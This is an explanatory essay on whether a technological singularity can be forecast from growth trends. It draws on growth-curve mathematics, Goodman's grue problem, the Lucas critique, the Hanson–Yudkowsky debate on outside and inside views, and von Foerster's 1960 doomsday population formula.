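# Can a technological singularity be predicted by extrapolating trends?

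## What a technological singularity is and what a forecast of one claims

A technological singularity is a supposed future period of technological progress far faster than any before it. In most versions of the idea, artificial intelligence (AI) is the cause, because once machines can design better machines, the speed of human researchers no longer limits progress. The word entered the discussion in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technical change. The statistician I. J. Good described the machine-driven version in 1965, and the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) popularised the name in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who argues largely from growth curves, brought the idea to a wide audience in 2005.

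Computing power and economic output have grown for a long time. Whether extending their growth curves gives evidence for a singularity depends on what the forecast claims, and forecasters have made rather different claims under that name.

### Three senses of the word

Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of the term, including a shift to a new form of social organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, and the point when progress is fastest and starts to slow. Three groups of meanings dominate: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), had already grouped the meanings in much the same way and distinguished a modest core claim from a strong one in each sense.

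Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean accelerating change. The core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so more change is coming than the recent past would suggest. The strong claim adds that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so a forecaster could predict fairly precisely when a future invention will arrive.

In Vinge's sense, a singularity is a prediction horizon. People have so far been the most intelligent beings on the planet, and every forecast of human affairs implicitly depends on their remaining so. That condition fails once something more intelligent is making the decisions. The strong form of the claim is that the future after that point is wholly unpredictable, because only an equal mind could predict what a superior one would do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves only a player of its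 own strength could foresee. But the example supports only a weaker claim, since a club player who cannot predict the machine's next move can still predict with great confidence who will win.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability, driven by AI that improves AI. If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design one better than any they could have built, and that machine can design a better one still. If each round brings a large enough gain soon enough, capability rises steeply. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats this as the core sense of "singularity". David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticises the hypothesis, describes the expected outcome as a break in human history, after which people's fate depends largely on how they deal with artificial agents.

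The loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones, is called recursive self-improvement. It can occur without an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study, applies the term "recursive self-improvement" both to cases where people still do nearly all the work and to cases where machines do all of it. It also includes loops that only speed up progress by some multiple and loops whose gains soon fizzle out. Evidence that AI now helps with AI research therefore shows that a loop exists, but not that it will lead to an explosion.

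In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay, Yudkowsky mainly objects to writers who mix different senses of "singularity." The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, to the year 2099 while also expecting smarter-than-human AI well before then. The forecaster is then predicting events after the point at which one of the strong claims says prediction becomes impossible. The forecaster is also assuming that chips will keep improving at the pace human engineers set, long after much faster minds have taken over the engineering.

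Of the three senses, only accelerating change is a claim about the course of a curve already in progress. The horizon is a claim about what forecasters can know, and an intelligence explosion is a claim about a cause, which might begin to operate while every chart still looks ordinary. Sandberg concludes that collections of historical data can probably neither support nor undermine these last two senses, because such data presuppose a large process already under way.

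### The shapes of growth

Claims about acceleration are also claims about the shape of growth, which depends on how the speed of growth varies with the level already reached. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the quantity has a constant doubling time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage keeps rising. In the simplest case, the speed of growth is proportional to the square of the level, which gives a curve of the form 1/(T − t), where t is the time and T is a fixed date. Logistic growth, the S-curve, is nearly exponential at first but slows as it nears a ceiling K, because its speed is proportional to the product of the level x and the remaining room, K − x.

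The formulas below are invented for illustration. All four curves start at 0.1 and stand at exactly 1 when t = 9.

| Curve | Formula for x | t = 0 | t = 5 | t = 9 | t = 9.9 | t = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.1 + 0.1t | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.09 | 2.1 |
| Exponential | 0.1 × 10^(t/9) | 0.1 | 0.36 | 1 | 1.26 | 16.7 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(10 − t) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 10 | none |
| Logistic (ceiling 2) | 2/(1 + 19^(1 − t/9)) | 0.1 | 0.43 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.95 |

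The exponential in the table doubles about every 2.7 units of time, whether at t = 0 or t = 1,000, so no date on it is special. On a chart it seems to have a "knee" where it turns upward, but the knee's position depends on the chart's scale, so a forecaster can't use it to date the singularity. If the vertical axis covers ten times the range, the same knee appears nine units later, because the curve takes nine units to grow tenfold.

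The hyperbola does have a special date, and no change of scale removes it. Its first doubling takes 5 units of time, the next 2.5, the next 1.25, and so on, so the endless series of doublings takes 10 units in total. At t = 10 the formula has no finite value, and after that it gives negative numbers, which are impossible for a population or a computer's speed. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. Chalmers describes a process that would produce one. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are programs running on the latest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and the times for the whole endless series add up to four years.

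The infinite value is physically impossible, and Sandberg found few writers, if any, who think infinite progress plausible. But he thinks it a mistake to dismiss the whole idea for that reason. Theories of gravity also contain infinities, which physicists take to mark the limits of where the theory applies. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the date T similarly, as the point before which something outside the model must take over. A hyperbola that fits for only a short time could still fit over an enormous range of capability.

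Faster-than-exponential, or super-exponential, growth need not lead to a finite-time singularity. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising, so the curve eventually overtakes every exponential. The same study shows that if the speed of growth is proportional to x multiplied by its own logarithm, the result is a double exponential. One such curve starts at 2, reaches 6.6, 168 and 1.1 million at t = 1, 2 and 3, and has a finite value at every later date. The distinction might matter little to people living through such growth, but it matters a good deal to a forecaster, because only a curve with a finite-time singularity supplies a date of its own.

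Sceptics favour the logistic curve, or S-curve. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the forecaster Theodore Modis argues that every natural process that looks exponential eventually turns out to follow an S-curve, which excludes runaway growth. Whether an S-curve also rules out a technological singularity depends on the height of its ceiling. In the table, the ceiling is twice the level at t = 9, so little growth follows. If the ceiling were a million times today's level, the years of steep growth below it would fit the broad definition of a singularity.

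A dramatic event also does not require acceleration. Sandberg describes a case in which machine intelligence rises linearly from a very low level while human intelligence stays constant. Observers who are poor at distinguishing between machines of low intelligence notice almost no progress for decades. Machine intelligence then passes through the narrow range of human intelligence, and to those observers the machines seem to leap ahead. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond the human level, would have arrived on a linear trend.

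### Four questions in one forecast

Any singularity forecast answers several questions at once: whether an acceleration would occur, when, how fast and how far it would go, and how well the people who make such forecasts have done before. Each question needs its own kind of evidence. Vinge's essay touches on all of them within a few pages.

Vinge argues that a singularity will happen by pointing to a cause. Progress will speed up when intelligence greater than ours drives it, since faster minds can try out ideas faster. He also says a singularity would never happen if the brain's computing power turned out to be vastly greater than most researchers supposed. Engineers would then fail to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, and no machine would ever "wake up". One can argue about whether a singularity will happen and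 leave its date almost entirely open, as Chalmers does when he takes "before long" to mean within centuries.

Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, a window he based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. His argument for runaway acceleration rests on a cause rather than that trend, so a reader can reject either the dates or the argument without rejecting the other.

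How fast and how far it would go are again separate questions. Vinge considers a transformation within a month or two, or even a day or two, but admits that he has only analogies to go on. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion "very likely" but predicts a slow takeoff, the usual name for the climb to far-superhuman capability, according to a contributor to *What are the differences between a singularity…*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. The speed depends largely on which work the machines take over. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes feedback through better software, better chip technology and more chip production. A round of the software loop takes as long as training a new model, while a round of the production loop requires new factories. How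 far the growth would go depends on its ceiling, and the early part of a curve may contain very little information about that.

Vinge mentions a remark by the writer Charles Platt that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years, and responds by committing himself to specific years. Chalmers takes the forecasters' record more seriously. He says that pioneers of one AI method after another made optimistic predictions, many of them reasonable at the time, and that disappointment followed. A bad record is strongest as evidence against the next date from the same sort of forecaster. It is weaker evidence against an acceleration occurring at all, but it still matters because repeated failure suggests that the problem is harder than the people working on it believed.

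### The claim about method, weak and strong

Extrapolation means fitting a curve to past data and reading future values off it, without modeling what produces the data. A causal model describes what produces the growth, so it can be used to predict what happens if a cause changes, for example if machines replace the people who design chips. The claim that growth curves alone cannot show whether a singularity will happen has a stronger and a weaker version, and its defenders do not always specify which they mean.

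In the weak version, trends count as evidence but are not enough on their own, and anyone who extends one must also explain why the process behind it will continue, speed up or stall. In the strong version, no record of past growth, however long or regular, should change anyone's estimate of whether a singularity will come.

Sandberg's remark that historical data can probably neither support nor dispute an intelligence explosion tends to support the strong version, but his survey also contains evidence against it. He observes that large-scale technological trends have often been stable, and he holds that a growth model's plausibility depends mostly on how well it fits the past and present, which only trend data can test. Chalmers calls hardware extrapolation a poor guide to the arrival of human-level AI on the grounds that the bottleneck in 2010 was software. This is a causal argument that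 forecasters had picked the wrong trend. It does not support the strong version, because a different trend could still be a better guide.

The strong version would also rule out some of the sceptics' evidence. Modis supports his case with signs of a slowdown, including his finding that the output of the US economy no longer grows exponentially. If trends are no evidence about whether a singularity will happen, he can't use a slowdown to argue against one.

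The strong version is false if even one series justifies changing the odds of a singularity, even slightly. The weak version is harder to refute, because it is false only if some series can distinguish coming runaway growth from a coming plateau without any account of the series' causes. Both versions can be tested against the long histories of population, output and computing, as well as growth models, measurements of research and the record of past forecasts.

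## Why a projected curve depends on its cause

A forecaster who extends a curve infers that because a quantity has followed some formula up to now, it will follow the same formula for the next ten or fifty years. This assumes that whatever produced the series will go on producing it in the same way. Few forecasters write this assumption down, and often it is so safe that nobody notices the omission. Babylonian astronomers had no theory of orbits, but they predicted eclipses well from an eighteen-year cycle in their records because nothing disturbed the orbits.

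A stock joke illustrates the premise: razors have gone from one blade to two and then to five, so they will soon have thousands. *The Economist* graphed the trend in March 2006. It said that with only five data points, it was hard to be sure which curve the blades were on, in a passage reproduced in Improbable Research's *Infinitesimal razor blades* (2006). A power law put the 14-bladed razor in 2100, but the latest launches looked more like a hyperbola. In that case, "blade hyperdrive" was only a few years off, according to a longer extract on a shaving forum (*The Economist has a look at shaving*). One reader joked that the graph clearly showed the end of shaving as we know it by 2015, in a blog discussion titled *for cosma shalizi daniel davies etc* (2006).

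Razors gain blades because a marketing department wants one more. Each addition makes the razor bigger and heavier, as a Gillette spokeswoman explained in the article, so engineers have to make the blades thinner and set them closer together. Readers laugh at the forecast because they know how razors are made and used. The graph doesn't include that knowledge, so even five hundred data points would not make the forecast credible.

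### Which regularities can be projected

The same five data points gave a razor with fourteen blades under one formula and infinitely many under another. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that more data never removes this kind of choice. He invented the word "grue" to describe anything that is green and examined before some future date t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The record fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they imply different colors for every emerald not examined before t.

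Goodman answered the objection that "grue" refers to a date by arguing that this depends on which words one starts with. "Bleen", the reverse of "grue", applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to all other things if they are green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find both words simple and would need a date to explain "green". Growth curves present a less contrived version of the same problem. Exponential growth is a straight line on a chart of a quantity's logarithm, while hyperbolic growth is a straight line on a chart of its reciprocal, falling to zero at the date T. If the series is short or noisy, a straight line can fit well on both charts, so two forecasters can extend the same data and only one will predict a finite-time singularity.

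Goodman's solution was to project terms that people have often projected before, such as "green" rather than "grue". He called these terms entrenched. This describes our habits fairly well, but it helps little in choosing between an exponential and an S-curve for growth, because forecasters have long used both.

Most people would rather justify a projection by appealing to a mechanism. In another of Goodman's examples, finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that other pieces do, but finding that one man in a room is a third son doesn't support the claim that the other men there are. This is because something about copper makes it conduct, whereas being in the room doesn't make a man a third son. But people learn about mechanisms by projecting other regularities, so a causal account is only as reliable as the evidence for it.

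### Forecasting when the structure changes

Economists faced this problem when governments wanted to know what would happen if they changed a policy. In November 1941, the economist Jakob Marschak asked the Rockefeller Foundation for money to employ a younger Norwegian colleague, Trygve Haavelmo. In his note, quoted by Bjerkholt (2010) in *The “Meteorological” and the “Engineering” Type of Econometric Inference*, Marschak recommended Haavelmo as one of the very few people who understood that predicting events nobody controls is a different problem from estimating what a policy will do. He called the first kind of inference "meteorological" and the second "engineering", and warned that the two often need quite different coefficients.

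Haavelmo illustrated this with a car. Speed tests on a flat, dry road will give a precise relation between pressure on the accelerator and the car's speed, and a driver on that road needs to know nothing else. But the relation doesn't explain how the car works, and it may fail as soon as some part of the engine changes.

In 1953 Marschak worked out the distinction for a firm that pays a tax on its output. If the tax rate has never changed and will not change, an analyst can predict future output well enough by fitting a curve to past output. If the rate has changed several times before, the analyst can plot output against it and read off the effect of the next change, again without a theory of the firm. The analyst needs a theory when the rate has always been the same and is about to change, because the response then has to be derived from what customers will pay and what production costs.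 Even then, Marschak asked only for the parts of the model, or combinations of parts, needed to answer the question.

Heckman (2023), in *Econometric Causality*, similarly distinguishes two forecasting problems. The first is applying a policy's measured effect in one setting to another, which policy analysts do routinely. The second is forecasting the effects of a policy that nobody has tried, which requires a structural model, meaning one that describes the processes that produce the data.

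The best-known warning of this kind is the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Robert Lucas (1976) criticized the use of large statistical models to choose economic policies. One of his examples was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of inflation to be high when employment and output are high. Models fitted to past data implied that a government could permanently raise output by accepting permanently higher inflation.

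Lucas showed how such a relation could be real in the data and still useless as a guide to that policy. In his model, sellers see the price of their own goods rise but cannot tell at once whether demand for those goods has grown or all prices are going up. They guess that the rise is partly due to demand for their own goods, so they produce more. Output therefore rises above its trend only when inflation is higher than sellers expected. Suppose that each percentage point of unexpected inflation adds half a percent to output, and that sellers have come to expect 2% inflation. In years of 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend. A statistician who plots output against inflation over many such years finds a steady relation and advises the government to hold inflation at 4% for good. Once sellers expect 4%, output falls back to its trend, while inflation stays at 4%.

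Lucas accepted that the models forecast well from quarter to quarter, but he thought this success was beside the point. Forecasters refitted their equations frequently, rarely used data from before 1947, and adjusted their estimates by the size of their latest errors. Such frequent updating can track a slowly drifting economy. But in the statistical model Lucas used to describe this practice, where the coefficients change at random, short-run errors can be small even though the long-run variance is infinite. Similarly, someone who has correctly predicted the next year's computing power ten times has shown skill at one-year forecasts, but this is fairly weak evidence that they can predict computing power after machines take over chip design.

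Predicting a singularity means claiming that the structure behind the trend will change. Up to now, the amount of research has depended on how many people could be trained and paid to do it. Technology affects that number only slowly, through population, wealth and education. If AI systems do the research, the amount will depend on how many of them can run and how good they are, and both of those result from research. That change would be like Marschak's case of a tax that has always been constant and is about to change.

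The singularity argument uses Lucas's general point that a fitted relation holds only while the arrangements behind it hold. But his coefficients shift because people change their expectations, and in a footnote he set technological change apart as a source of drift that a random walk probably describes well. The singularity argument therefore requires a separate account of which arrangements change and what follows.

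### Two worlds with the same history

A small model makes the point exact. Let y be the level of technology and L the amount of research labour, and suppose that technology improves according to

y' = 0.2 × L × y,

where y' is the speed at which y rises. Choose the units so that L = 1 for the existing body of human researchers and y = 1 in year 20. While L stays at 1, technology grows at a continuous rate of 20% a year and doubles about every three and a half years. Two worlds share this history from year 0 to year 20, to the last decimal place.

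In the first world, people go on doing the research and L stays at 1. In the second, machines take over the research in year 20, and after that research labour is proportional to the level of technology, so that L = y. The equation then becomes y' = 0.2y². Its solution is y = 1/(1 − 0.2s), where s is the number of years since the change, and y grows without limit as s approaches 5.

| Year | Technology, first world | Technology, second world | Growth rate, second world |
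|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 20% |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 21 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 25% |
| 22 | 1.49 | 1.67 | 33% |
| 23 | 1.82 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 24 | 2.23 | 5 | 100% |
| 24.5 | 2.46 | 10 | 200% |
| 25 | 2.72 | none | none |

A steady trend does not rule out a singularity. The two worlds are identical until year 20, and even at the changeover the growth rate climbs from 20% without a jump. A forecaster who fitted an exponential in year 19 would have found that it matched the data exactly, but the forecast would have been right for one world and wildly wrong for the other.

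A rising growth rate does not establish that a singularity is coming either, as the same two equations show. In a third world with the opposite history, research labour grows in step with technology for twenty years, perhaps because each advance makes it possible to feed and educate more researchers. The growth rate of technology climbs from 4% a year to 20%, and a hyperbola fits every point. The fitted curve reaches infinity five years later. But if the supply of new researchers runs out at the end of the twenty years, the feedback stops and L stays fixed at 1. From that point technology grows at 20% a year, and after five years it stands at 2.72, as in the first world.

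The second world's curve looks like one of Goodman's inventions because it is exponential until year 20 and hyperbolic afterwards. But the same causal law produces both parts, and only L changes. This causal description gives us a reason to expect the curve to bend at year 20. It gives us no reason to believe that machines will take over the research, which the example assumes.

Even someone who accepts the takeover cannot predict its result from the past curve alone. Doubling research labour may less than double the speed of progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work. We can represent this by replacing L in the equation with L raised to a power λ. While L = 1, every value of λ fits the twenty years perfectly, because 1 to any power is 1. After the takeover, the predictions differ. With λ = 1 the model diverges in five years and with λ = 0.5 in ten, while with λ = 0 extra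 labour is useless and the exponential continues forever. A fuller equation, in which ideas also become harder to find, allows a still wider range of outcomes.

Economists call this an identification problem. In *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, Heckman (1999) writes that many causal models can fit the same data, and that only added assumptions or added variation can separate them. He counts this among the main discoveries of twentieth-century econometrics. His standard example is a market, where each recorded price and quantity is a point at which supply and demand met, so even a long list of points doesn't reveal either curve. If something such as a bad harvest shifts supply but not demand, the points begin to trace the demand curve. The corresponding evidence for λ would come from a time or place where research labour changed for some outside reason, and would show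 whether progress responded.

### The case for the record of similar cases

These points favour forecasting from causes, but causal models have an unimpressive record in economics. Economists who followed Lucas tried to build models on parameters that would not change with policy, such as people's tastes and the available technology. Heckman wrote in 1999 that the results of this structural approach were "at best, mixed". It had found few stable parameters, and many researchers did not believe its estimates. Statistical models that assumed less about causes described the data more accurately. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) argues that the models economists designed to escape the critique are also subject to it. Since causal models of prices and wages have done so poorly even with decades of data, a causal model of machines that nobody has yet built deserves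 considerable suspicion.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, raised this suspicion in a dispute with Yudkowsky in 2008, on a blog they both wrote for. The dispute was mainly about whether a single AI project could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world, but much of it was about how to forecast. Psychologists distinguish the inside view, which forecasts from the details of the case, from the outside view, which forecasts from the record of similar cases. The outside view is often more accurate. In a 1994 study, the psychologist Roger Buehler and colleagues asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and they took 55. Each student knew far more about their own thesis than an outsider did, but an outsider who asked only how long theses usually take would have made a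 better forecast.

Hanson argued in the post *Test Near, Apply Far* that it is far too easy to invent new mechanisms, theories and concepts. A story about self-improving machines can be coherent and vivid, but so could countless other stories. We can find out which ideas are useful by trying them on cases close at hand, where data are plentiful and mistakes soon come to light. The distant future is the worst place to try out a new idea, because any mistakes will go uncorrected for decades. He therefore preferred to treat advanced AI as a possible successor to earlier jumps in the economy's growth rate, such as those that came with farming and industry.

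He also had a substantive reason to doubt that smarter designers must mean faster progress. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades, but Moore's law had not sped up, because the design problems had become harder at the same time. The trend therefore already included the effect of machine help with research, the same cause that is supposed to accelerate it. This counts against treating such help as entirely new, though how strongly depends on whether the effects of helping human engineers are a good guide to the effects of replacing them.

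Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for cases like the theses. He held that it works there because the next thesis comes out of the same process as the earlier ones, with similar students doing similar tasks and going wrong in similar ways. An AI that rewrites its own design has no such predecessors. Farming and industry changed what human brains could accomplish but not the brains themselves, so their record is no guide to what happens when the inventor improves too. For cases with no proper comparison class, Yudkowsky recommended what he called a weak inside view, in which the forecaster reasons about causes but draws only rough, qualitative conclusions, such as that progress will be much faster, without giving a date or a growth rate.

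He added that the historical record does not determine which comparison class to use. Hanson compared AI with farming and industry. Someone else might compare it with the evolution of the human brain, other software projects, or earlier predictions of the end of the world, and each class gives a different forecast. When Hanson asked for concepts that historical evidence had already confirmed, Yudkowsky replied that such evidence usually confirms several at once, which is the same problem Goodman and Heckman described.

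Hanson rejected the choice between surface resemblance and insight into causes, because all reasoning about a new thing keeps some details and leaves out others. To work out how hard a hammer will hit, whether it is new or old, one needs its length and the weight of its head but not its colour. He argued that AI can likewise be compared with earlier cases, despite its novelty. It still involves innovation, investment, and firms that compete with and copy one another, and economists have concepts for these that have proved useful in many earlier cases. Anyone proposing a new concept, such as a general power of self-improvement, should first show that it explains something closely related.

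Yudkowsky's position is stronger on one point, because a forecaster must make a causal judgement about which features affect the outcome to say which past cases resemble a new one. The outside view therefore also relies on the hidden premise that the process behind the earlier cases will produce the next one. Hanson's position is stronger on another point, because a forecast of only "much faster" is hard to prove wrong, and people can easily cite novelty to excuse an idea that has never passed a test.

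Both positions are compatible with requiring a causal model that has already predicted something. For the two-worlds model, that would mean estimating λ from countries, industries or decades in which the number of human researchers changed. Such an estimate would answer most of Hanson's complaint, but it would not settle Yudkowsky's point that machine researchers may differ from people in ways that no data on people can show.

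### Sceptics who project steady growth

Skeptics also rely on the hidden premise. Someone who concludes from a century of steady economic growth that no singularity is coming assumes that people will keep doing the research. Modis makes a similar assumption with his S-curves, because a ceiling estimated from past data holds only if the circumstances that set it stay the same.

Big changes of structure are rare, which is a strong argument for assuming that a trend will continue over the next year or two. If such changes come once in a century, an exponential will usually still hold next year, but there is a substantial chance of a change within fifty years. The argument also depends on an estimate of how often structures change, and a forecaster cannot get that estimate from a steady curve over a period with no such change.

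Sceptics have stronger arguments than the steadiness of the curve. They can argue that machines will take over only part of research, so the people who do the rest will limit progress, or that the difficulty of finding new ideas will grow faster than machine labour. Either effect would prevent runaway growth in the second world, though measurement could prove either claim wrong.

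## Curves fitted to world population and economic output

The best-known attempt to date a finite-time singularity from historical data used world population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, that the population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed. World population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion, according to a Slovenian news article, *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*.

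### The doomsday formula

The three authors searched the literature for estimates of world population since the time of Christ. They dropped any that seemed to copy one another, which left 24, the latest from 1958. They also had a reason to expect something faster than exponential growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth slows as their numbers rise and follows an S-curve. People can communicate and cooperate, and a larger population might be better at overcoming famine and disease. In that case the growth rate would rise with the population:

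dN/dt = aN^(1+k)

Here N is the number of people and a is a constant. If k is zero, growth is exponential. If k is above zero, N reaches infinity at a finite date. The best fit gave a k of about 1.01 (the paper prints its reciprocal, 0.990), which means that whenever the population doubled, its growth rate roughly doubled too. The fitted curve was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. It typically missed the 24 estimates by about 7%. The date 2026.87 falls on 13 November, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

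| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 1 January 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For about thirty years, the world's population was ahead of a formula that predicted it would become infinite. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), writes that the formula, a hyperbola, was consistently more accurate than conventional demographic projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. In SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern says that population began to fall behind the formula around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms refitted the model with the newer data and reported in *Doomsday, Friday November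 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (2010) that the data no longer supported the model.

Growth rates show the break much earlier. The economist Michael Kremer compiled a table of world population from one million BCE to 1990 and used it in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) to test a theory of the same acceleration. In his table, population grew by an average of 2.0% a year in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 1.8% in the 1980s. The formula predicted 1.6%, 1.9% and 2.4% for the same decades. The acceleration had therefore ended by the 1970s, but population was already above the formula's prediction, which hid the change for another two decades.

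### How seriously the authors meant it

The date was partly a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. He had trained as a stage magician and never publicly explained the joke. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern describes von Foerster's papers. A draft had humanity "choke" to death on that day, while the published version has our descendants "squeezed to death". Von Foerster once sent *Science* a withering reply to a critical letter, then learned that the letter was a joke and hurriedly rewrote his reply.

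"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" forecast what would happen if world population went on growing as it had for two thousand years. Its mathematics was serious, and so was its proposal for preventing that outcome: a "peoplo-stat", or social thermostat, that would hold population steady by reducing the average family to slightly more than two children.

Others who used the equation dropped the condition. MacEachern found that textbook writers in genetics, ecology and demography usually took the equation at face value into the 1980s. In 1963 a chemical industry witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the coming population explosion made pesticides necessary. The missed date therefore counts more against those who used the equation as a plain forecast than against those who proposed it.

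### More people, more ideas, more people

Von Foerster and his students had only a loose idea of why a larger population should grow faster. Kremer supplied a mechanism with two parts. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that better technology lets the land feed more people, so population rises until income per head returns to its old level. The second is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something. The cost of inventing something doesn't depend on how many people use it, so a larger population produces more useful ideas for everyone.

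Let A be the level of technology, p the population and g the inventiveness of each person. The growth rate of technology is then gp. In Kremer's model, output is A × p^α, where α is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per head is A × p^(α−1). If it always returns to the same level, population must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. The growth rate of population is therefore

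gp/(1 − α),

which is proportional to p. This is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1, derived from assumptions about food and inventors. If land receives a third of output, α is two thirds, and a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

Kremer also compared societies that could not exchange technology for thousands of years. If more people produce more ideas, the societies that began with larger populations should have advanced faster, and he found that they had. This is stronger evidence than another good fit to the world total, because it compares places that differed in population, the supposed cause.

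The first part of the mechanism stopped working when birth rates fell. Technology continued to raise output, but the gains raised income per head instead of family size. World population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), and the global birth rate is now less than half its 1960 level. Kremer allowed for this in a fuller version of his model, but he built it thirty years after the peak. In that version, if population takes time to catch up with technology, income per head gradually rises, and if richer people have fewer children, population growth eventually falls.

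In a 2019 essay that he labelled very speculative and credited largely to conversations with Paul Christiano, the essayist Scott Alexander argued that the world economy was on course for a singularity until about 1960. Its doubling time had been shrinking for thousands of years, but then stopped shrinking. Alexander's explanation was that extra output had once led to more people, some of whom invented things, whereas industrial societies turned more of it into machines such as tractors, which can do the work of many farmhands but can't invent anything. He suggested that AI could restore the link between output and invention by letting money buy more researchers directly, and that hyperbolic growth might then resume.

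This account is more useful than the curve because it explains why growth accelerated, why the acceleration ended, and what would bring it back. But population and technology are less closely linked than it implies. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per head kept growing at around 1.7%. Alexander's explanation is that a rising share of people became researchers while new ideas became harder to find. That may well be right, but it means that two large trends happened to offset each other fairly closely for a long time.

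### What the curve alone could have shown

Von Foerster and his colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Alexander makes a similar claim about economic output: an Egyptian, a Roman or a Victorian with modern methods would have put the singularity in the early 21st century, give or take a century or two. Kremer's population table allows a rough check, because if k is exactly 1, any two population figures determine a hyperbola and so a date at which population becomes infinite.

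| Population figures used | Date of infinite population |
|---|---|
| 1000 BCE and 500 BCE | about 1 CE |
| 1 and 800 CE | 3517 |
| 1500 and 1600 | 1954 |
| 1700 and 1800 | 2010 |
| 1800 and 1900 | 2024 |
| 1960 and 1970 | 2015 |
| 1970 and 1980 | 2029 |
| 1980 and 1990 | 2040 |

The dates predicted from 1500 onwards agree fairly well. Earlier predictions are useless, and one made in Charlemagne's time would have been wrong by nearly 1,500 years. A forecast from two figures is noisier than a fit to the whole record, but Birchenall reaches a similar conclusion about the ancient data. He writes that someone in 200 BCE who extended Neolithic trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

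The last three rows show how the break looked at the time. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the projected date moved 25 years later in 20 years. On a true hyperbola it would have stayed the same, and under exponential growth it would have moved one year later each year. By 1990 an observer could therefore have seen from the curve alone that acceleration had stopped, but could not have known whether it had stopped for good. Population had also stalled between 200 and 400 CE and fallen during the Black Death, yet growth later resumed and became faster than ever.

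In 1960 the curve gave no sign of a slowdown, because growth was still speeding up. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in the Slovenian article, says that von Foerster's picture stopped being correct at just that moment, and that nobody could have known it then. Birth rates had already fallen in countries that had grown rich, so forecasters who considered causes had a reason to expect the same elsewhere. Demographers knew this, and it helped them predict the direction of the change but not its timing. For about thirty years their forecasts were still less accurate than the hyperbola.

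### Fits to world output

Later authors fitted curves to gross world product, the total output of the world economy, instead of population. Of these fits, Robin Hanson's differs most from a single smooth curve. His first forecast, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), came two years before his main paper. It described economic history as a sequence of exponential modes and suggested that a new one might begin within about fifty years. In the new mode, the economy's doubling time, then 15 years, would fall to between one month and four years.

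Hanson (2000) used a series of world economic output by the economic historian Brad De Long, extended to cover about two million years with newer population estimates for the period before 10,000 BCE. Hanson modelled output as a combination of three exponential growth modes, hunting, farming and industry. All three were present from the start, but the faster ones began so small that they became visible much later. Each mode grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson suggested that if this pattern continued, the next mode's doubling time would be measured in days.

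The forecast shrank from months or years to days between two papers by the same author, which suggests how little the data constrain it. Three modes give only two transitions from which to estimate a third. The pattern also doesn't show what the next mode would be. Growth stays finite within any one mode in Hanson's approach, but as David Roodman observes, an endless series of faster modes would also end in a singularity.

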